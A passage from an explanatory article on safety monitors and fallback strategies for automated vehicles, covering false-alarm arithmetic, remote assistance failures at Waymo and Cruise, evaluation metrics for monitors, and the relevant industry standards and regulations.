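| Slow down to 30 km/h | About 2 seconds | A short delay |
| Make a controlled stop | About 5 seconds in the lane, longer at the kerb | A blocked lane and a risk from behind |
| Ask a remote human | From several seconds to minutes | A waiting car and the human's time |
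| Hand over to the person at the wheel | From about 2 to 26 seconds in one simulator study | An interruption, and less trust in the next alert |

If a pedestrian is standing 40 metres ahead, the car will reach her in 2.9 seconds. Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes 14 metres, so it has to begin within 1.9 seconds. In general, an alarm is early enough to allow a full stop if

time for the check + time until braking starts ≤ (distance − braking distance) / speed.

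A check that needs five frames takes half a second, which leaves 1.4 seconds. That is plenty for a second sensor but too little for either kind of human help, so the car has to slow down before requesting help. Slowing to 30 km/h also cuts the hard-braking distance from 14 to 5 metres, which gives any later response a better chance of working.

### Alerts to the person at the wheel

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a simulator study in which drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control when asked, at 70 mph and with no emergency. At that speed a car travels more than 800 metres in 26 seconds. People usually respond faster when the danger is obvious, but they can grab the wheel before they have understood the scene. Designers also have to allow more than the average time, because many drivers take longer.

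An alert that arrives too late has no safety value, even if the check that triggered it was right. In Tempe, Uber's system alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact. That alert would pass a test that measured only whether the system had recognised the emergency.

An alert that gives a driver enough time to stop at one speed may come too late at a higher speed. The NTSB investigated a crash in Philadelphia in which a Ford driver failed to respond to stopped vehicles ahead. It cited possible causes including impairment, speeding, and disengagement from driving, probably through phone use and overreliance on the car's partial automation. The car was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The investigators concluded that at the speed limit, its collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. A driver who reacts in 1.5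 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 122 metres to stop from 72 mph and 59 metres from 45 mph, so a warning at 100 metres would leave enough room to stop only at the lower speed.

### A correct doubt and a wrong answer in Austin

The person who checks a driverless taxi's uncertain predictions may be in another state. On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the weather was clear. According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

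Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver went past. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The driver behind followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

While stationary, the car correctly flagged that it might not be able to proceed and sent the question to a human agent. The process then failed because a single wrong answer was enough to release the car. The NTSB's preliminary findings don't explain why the agent gave that answer.

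The signals can still be active after the agent answers "No". Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car stops 1,000 times for buses that it considers 95 percent likely to have active signals, and its estimates are well calibrated. The signals are active in 950 cases and inactive in 50. If the agent is wrong 2 percent of the time, he answers "No" in 19 of the 950 cases and in 49 of the other 50. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is therefore 19 in 68, or 28 percent, which is far too high for the car to drive past children.

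If a second agent independently answered "No", the chance would fall to about 0.8 percent. Alternatively, without a second agent, the car could stay stopped after a "No" until its own detector also stops reporting flashing lights. This would sometimes leave the car waiting behind a bus with faulty lights, but because the car is already stopped, the downside is mostly extra delay.

### The San Francisco power cut

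Remote assistance can also fail when too many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may occasionally ask a human to confirm its choice. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some responses came late enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots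 in waves.

A team of remote agents large enough for an ordinary day can be far too small when one event affects the whole fleet. Suppose 20 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. The fleet normally sends 10 a minute. If a power cut raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach an agent.

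According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the road could require moving particular cars first. This is hard if remote assistance handles each car separately.

Waymo's remedy is to give its cars more information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment. Sending fewer makes sense if nearly all of them were false alarms, but Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings isn't enough to judge this, because the company doesn't report how many cars asked for help, how often the human disagreed with the car or how long the answers took.

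Outsiders can't work out the normal load on remote staff either. In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven American operators, including Waymo and Tesla, about their remote assistance. All seven refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, according to his office's report. Without that rate, outsiders can't calculate how large a spike the staff could handle.

### The Cruise car that moved off again

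Two years before the stationary cars caused a nuisance in San Francisco, a robotaxi there caused serious harm because it didn't stay still. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which was empty and belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

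| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but the Cruise car doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.41 | The car's collision checker predicts an imminent impact |
| −0.25 | The car sends steering and braking commands |
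| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect, with the car already pulling over |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres |

Cruise wrote in January 2024 that its car had "unavoidably struck" a pedestrian. Koopman disagrees, citing the technical report to argue that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided the collision. At 18.4 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 4.8 metres to stop, so the car had about 0.2 seconds to respond, and it took about 0.5. A check that waited a few more frames to be sure would have used up those 0.2 seconds.

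The second movement was a fallback that went wrong. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on the type of collision, including where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It classified this one as a side impact and pulled over. Cruise's later summary adds that a mapping error contributed, because the car didn't recognise it was already in the outermost lane.

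So the choice of fallback depended on a prediction, and the car acted on it without an effective check, despite evidence against it. The car had last correctly classified the pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. A rule that a car must not move after losing track of a pedestrian beside it would have kept it stationary, however it had classified the collision. The car stopped because her legs caused wheel slip. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

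Engineers call the stopped state at the end of a fallback a "minimal risk condition". Despite the name, Koopman points out, it only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision. He also suggests that Cruise chose its design because the public had criticised the company for earlier cases when its cars stopped and blocked traffic.

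Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have had between 3 and 27 such collisions in the 271 million miles it has driven. Waiting a minute after every collision seems a small burden compared with that risk.

A Waymo car waited after hitting a student in Santa Monica. It had been travelling at 17 mph, braked, and stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The student had already walked there with minor injuries, but calling for help before moving the car would also have been right in a harder case, where the person could not walk away.

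### Ten thousand alarms for 95 errors

If stopping and waiting is so often the safer choice, a car could simply do it whenever a check raises an alarm. The arithmetic of rare errors makes this impractical. Suppose a detector gets one prediction in 10,000 wrong, and a check catches 95 percent of the wrong predictions and rejects 1 percent of the correct ones. In a million predictions:

| | Number | Rejected | Accepted |
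|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Correct | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

At ten predictions a second, a million predictions take about 28 hours. The car gets a real alarm about every 18 minutes and a false one every ten seconds, so fewer than 1 percent of the alarms are real.

If π is the share of predictions that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones that the check catches and a the share of correct ones that it rejects, then

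share of alarms that are real = π·d / ( π·d + (1 − π)·a ).

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate a has to fall to about 0.0095 percent, or roughly one false alarm in 10,500 correct predictions. A more accurate detector would require an even lower rate, because fewer of its predictions are wrong. If the detector made only one error in 100,000 predictions, the original check would raise about 1,050 false alarms for each real one.

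The check still lowers the error rate among accepted predictions from 100 per million to about 5 per million. Whether that is worth 9,999 false alarms depends on the fallback. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if catching an error prevents, on average, more than 105 times the harm that a false alarm causes. Consulting the lidar every ten seconds does almost no harm, so that condition is easy to meet. If the car instead asked a remote human every ten seconds, and each answer took 30 seconds, a single car would keep three people busy.

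Braking hard in response to a false alarm is itself dangerous. Smart Cities Dive reports that Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its American vehicles because the cars could brake unexpectedly when a cyclist or another vehicle approached from behind, increasing the risk of a collision.

Suppose the car brakes at 7 m/s² from 50 km/h. The driver behind is following one second back, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. That driver covers 21 metres before braking, but the gap is only 14 metres, so the cars collide. If the first car slows at 3 m/s² instead, the same driver stops in time. Braking gently after a doubtful alarm is therefore safer as well as more comfortable, as long as the car starts early enough.

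### Persistence and relevance

The car can react to fewer false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, three consecutive ones would have a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or occur about once in 28 hours of driving. A real miss that lasts 36 frames gives the check many chances to raise three alarms in a row. The car would not react to a wrong prediction that lasts only one frame, but the tracker usually smooths over those.

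But false alarms, like errors, tend to come in runs. If a false alarm in one frame has a 90 percent chance of continuing into the next, the 1 percent of correct frames that the check rejects will form runs that average ten frames and start about every 100 seconds. Since 81 percent of these runs last at least three frames, the three-frame rule only lengthens the interval between false alarms to about two minutes. It also delays every real alarm by 0.2 seconds, which was the entire margin in the Cruise crash. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time.

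The car can also ignore alarms that don't affect its planned path, such as a sensor disagreement about a parked car behind a fence. If only 5 percent of false alarms affect that path, the interval between false alarms the car must respond to grows in this example from two minutes to about 41.

A relevance filter has to include places from which someone could enter the car's path in the next few seconds. When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, she was in the next lane, and the Cruise car's own lane was clear. A filter that considered only the Cruise car's lane would have discarded the warning, and about two seconds later she landed in that lane. Including the wider area makes the filter safer but lets more false alarms through.

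These filters work better with a graded response than with a single threshold. After one alarm, the car could coast while comparing the camera with the lidar. It could brake if the alarm persisted or if the lidar also detected something in the path, and call a human only once it had stopped. Most false alarms would then cause only a slight slowdown. Engineers would still have to check that frequent small slowdowns didn't confuse drivers behind.

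### Why AUROC can mislead

Papers often summarise a monitor's performance by its AUROC, the measure of ranking quality also used for confidence scores. Many also report the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate, usually 95 percent, but either measure can leave out what matters in a car.

Two hypothetical monitors, A and B, score a model's predictions. Monitor A scores half of the wrong predictions above all the others and the rest at random. Monitor B scores half of the correct predictions below all the others and the rest at random.

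| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 75% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate when catching 95% of errors | 90% | 47.5% |
| Errors caught at a false-alarm rate of 1% | 50.5% | 2% |

The two monitors have the same AUROC, and B has the lower false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection. But detecting that many errors means false alarms on almost half of the correct predictions, which a car could never tolerate. At a false-alarm rate closer to what a car could tolerate, A catches 25 times as many errors as B. Engineers should therefore first work out how many false alarms the fallback can handle, then compare how many errors each monitor catches at that level.

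### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Even that comparison treats every error as equally harmful and every false alarm as equally costly. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed measuring what happens to the whole system. They give each outcome a safety score and a mission score, where the mission is whatever the system is supposed to accomplish, and average over many situations:

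- safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it;
- residual hazard = safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor;
- availability cost = mission score without the monitor − mission score with it.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the model's total hazard without a monitor. In the simplest version, each measure is a count divided by the number of predictions. The check in the dusk example caught 15 of 20 errors in 1,000 frames and raised 60 false alarms, so its safety gain is 0.015, its residual hazard is 0.005 and its availability cost is 0.060.

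An experiment in the CARLA simulator showed that the full version can produce a very different result. A pedestrian stepped out between parked cars in front of a car with an emergency braking system. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with faults in the camera images, such as smoke, sun flare and noise. Their monitor stopped the car if the image contrast fell too low or if boxes appeared implausibly from one frame to the next.

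| | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting wrong and correct frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Counting accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured per frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and unnecessarily rejected only 6.5 percent of frames. When its rejections stopped the car, it prevented half of the accidents but cut driving time by 80 percent. Driving time fell so much because each stop ended the run, so a single false alarm eliminated all the remaining frames. Each run had 220 frames, and if false alarms had occurred independently on 6.5 percent of them, hardly any run would have finished.

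The 80 percent figure is too harsh, because a real car could start again after stopping, and the experiment also overstates the safety gain, because the simulated car stopped instantly. But it shows why a false-alarm rate for single frames means little until we know what the car does after an alarm.

A false alarm can also reduce safety directly. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone that has to land in an emergency and picks a spot from its camera image. If the monitor rejects every spot, the drone turns off its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80 percent of the hazard as measured by the unsafe spots it rejected, but about a third as measured by where the drone landed. The second figure is lower because the monitor sometimes rejected a safe spot when there was no better one.

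*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* has since applied these measures to a monitor for a car's perception. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used them for aircraft in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They combined three monitors for a detector that locates the runway in images taken during landing. The first checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits for a normal approach. The second checks the image's brightness, saturation and similar properties against the training data. The third is a box monitor on values inside the network.

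The detector made an error on 20.2 percent of 2,212 test images, partly because the researchers required its boxes to be unusually accurate. The published measures convert to these shares:

| Monitor | Errors caught | All images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach limits | 23% | 21% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 11% | 18.1% |
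| All three | 48% | 41% | 17.7% |

Of the three monitors, only the one inside the network was clearly more likely to reject wrong predictions than correct ones. By itself it achieved most of the reduction in the error rate, with about a quarter of the rejections. The other two did little better than chance on this test. Dario and colleagues correctly emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of their separate catches, but rejecting 41 percent of the images at random would also catch about 41 percent of the errors.

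The approach limits are meant to identify situations the detector wasn't designed for, not to predict its errors. Rejecting the detector's output outside those limits is a sound precaution even when the output is right. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the current loss of availability is too high for safety-critical use.

They then degraded the images. With the mildest added noise, the monitor of image properties caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8 percent of the images. With a medium level of "frosted" blur, it caught only 16 percent of the errors. They consider frequent rejections acceptable because such degraded images are rare in practice. A pilot who can land without the system might agree, but a driverless car that enters an hour of fog would need a fallback that works for the whole hour.

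### Errors needed to measure a miss rate

All of these measures depend on having enough real errors. By the rule of three, a monitor must catch all of about 60 errors to show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 percent, and all of about 300 to show that it misses fewer than 1 percent. A monitor that misses 5 percent of errors will normally miss some during the test. If it misses 5 out of 105, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is about 10 percent.

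These errors take a long time to collect when the model is good. If one prediction in 10,000 is wrong, a car processing ten frames a second produces an error about every 17 minutes, so collecting 300 takes 83 hours of driving. But the errors have to be independent. If they come in runs of 36 frames with the same cause, the car produces one run every ten hours, and collecting 300 independent errors takes 3,000 hours.

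Someone also has to find the errors that the monitor missed. In the million predictions above, 5 errors remain among the 989,906 accepted ones. An engineer who checked 10,000 accepted predictions at random would probably find none of the errors. Comparing the detector's output with lidar or later frames can narrow the search, though it won't reveal errors that also appear in the data used for comparison.

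The published tests are small by this standard. In Guerin and colleagues' 53 runs, there were 8 accidents without the monitor, and the monitor prevented 4 of them. That result is compatible with a true prevention rate anywhere from about 16 to 84 percent. Dario and colleagues had about 447 images with wrong predictions, which would be enough for a fairly precise estimate if the images were independent. But the test images came from only 79 runways, and images of the same runway tend to resemble each other.

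Engineers can create errors deliberately, as Bansal and colleagues did, but such tests measure how well the fallback works, not how often the monitor misses natural errors.

### What standards and regulations require

Car industry standards cover fallbacks in more detail than the accuracy of the checks that trigger them. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, assigns most hazards a level from A to D. Borg and colleagues explain that the level combines how likely the situation is, how severe the harm could be and how well the driver could control it. A driverless car has no driver to take control, so the fallback has to do what the standard otherwise assigns to the driver. Borg and colleagues recommend a "safety cage" around the network, which is similar to switching to a simpler controller.

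ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on insufficient designs, lists ways to reduce risk, including restricting a function and handing control back to the driver. It also calls for manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles in the field for unforeseen hazards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to AI components and includes measures to take during operation. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than an international standard.

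UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped write, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. It also calls for performance indicators that show when a claim in the argument no longer holds. A manufacturer could use a monitor's miss rate as one of these. All three documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and they let the manufacturer choose and require it to justify the rates of missed errors and false alarms.

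UN and EU rules are binding where they apply. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways by themselves while a person stays ready to take over. The system must continuously check itself for failures. When it reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over, and if the driver doesn't respond, it brings the car to a stop. Unless there is a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the signal before it starts stopping the car, and it should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s².

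At 130 km/h, the highest speed the amended regulation allows, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at that rate. It therefore has to drive itself safely for about half a kilometre after issuing a takeover request. This works if the doubt concerns something further ahead, such as the end of the motorway. If the doubt is about whether the detector works at all, the car needs a second channel that can keep it driving safely for those 19 seconds.

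The EU adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 in August 2022 for fully automated vehicles, which can't rely on a driver. It requires the system to recognise failures and the limits of its operational design domain, and to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition when it can't continue. It doesn't set a maximum miss rate for the checks that detect these failures and limits.
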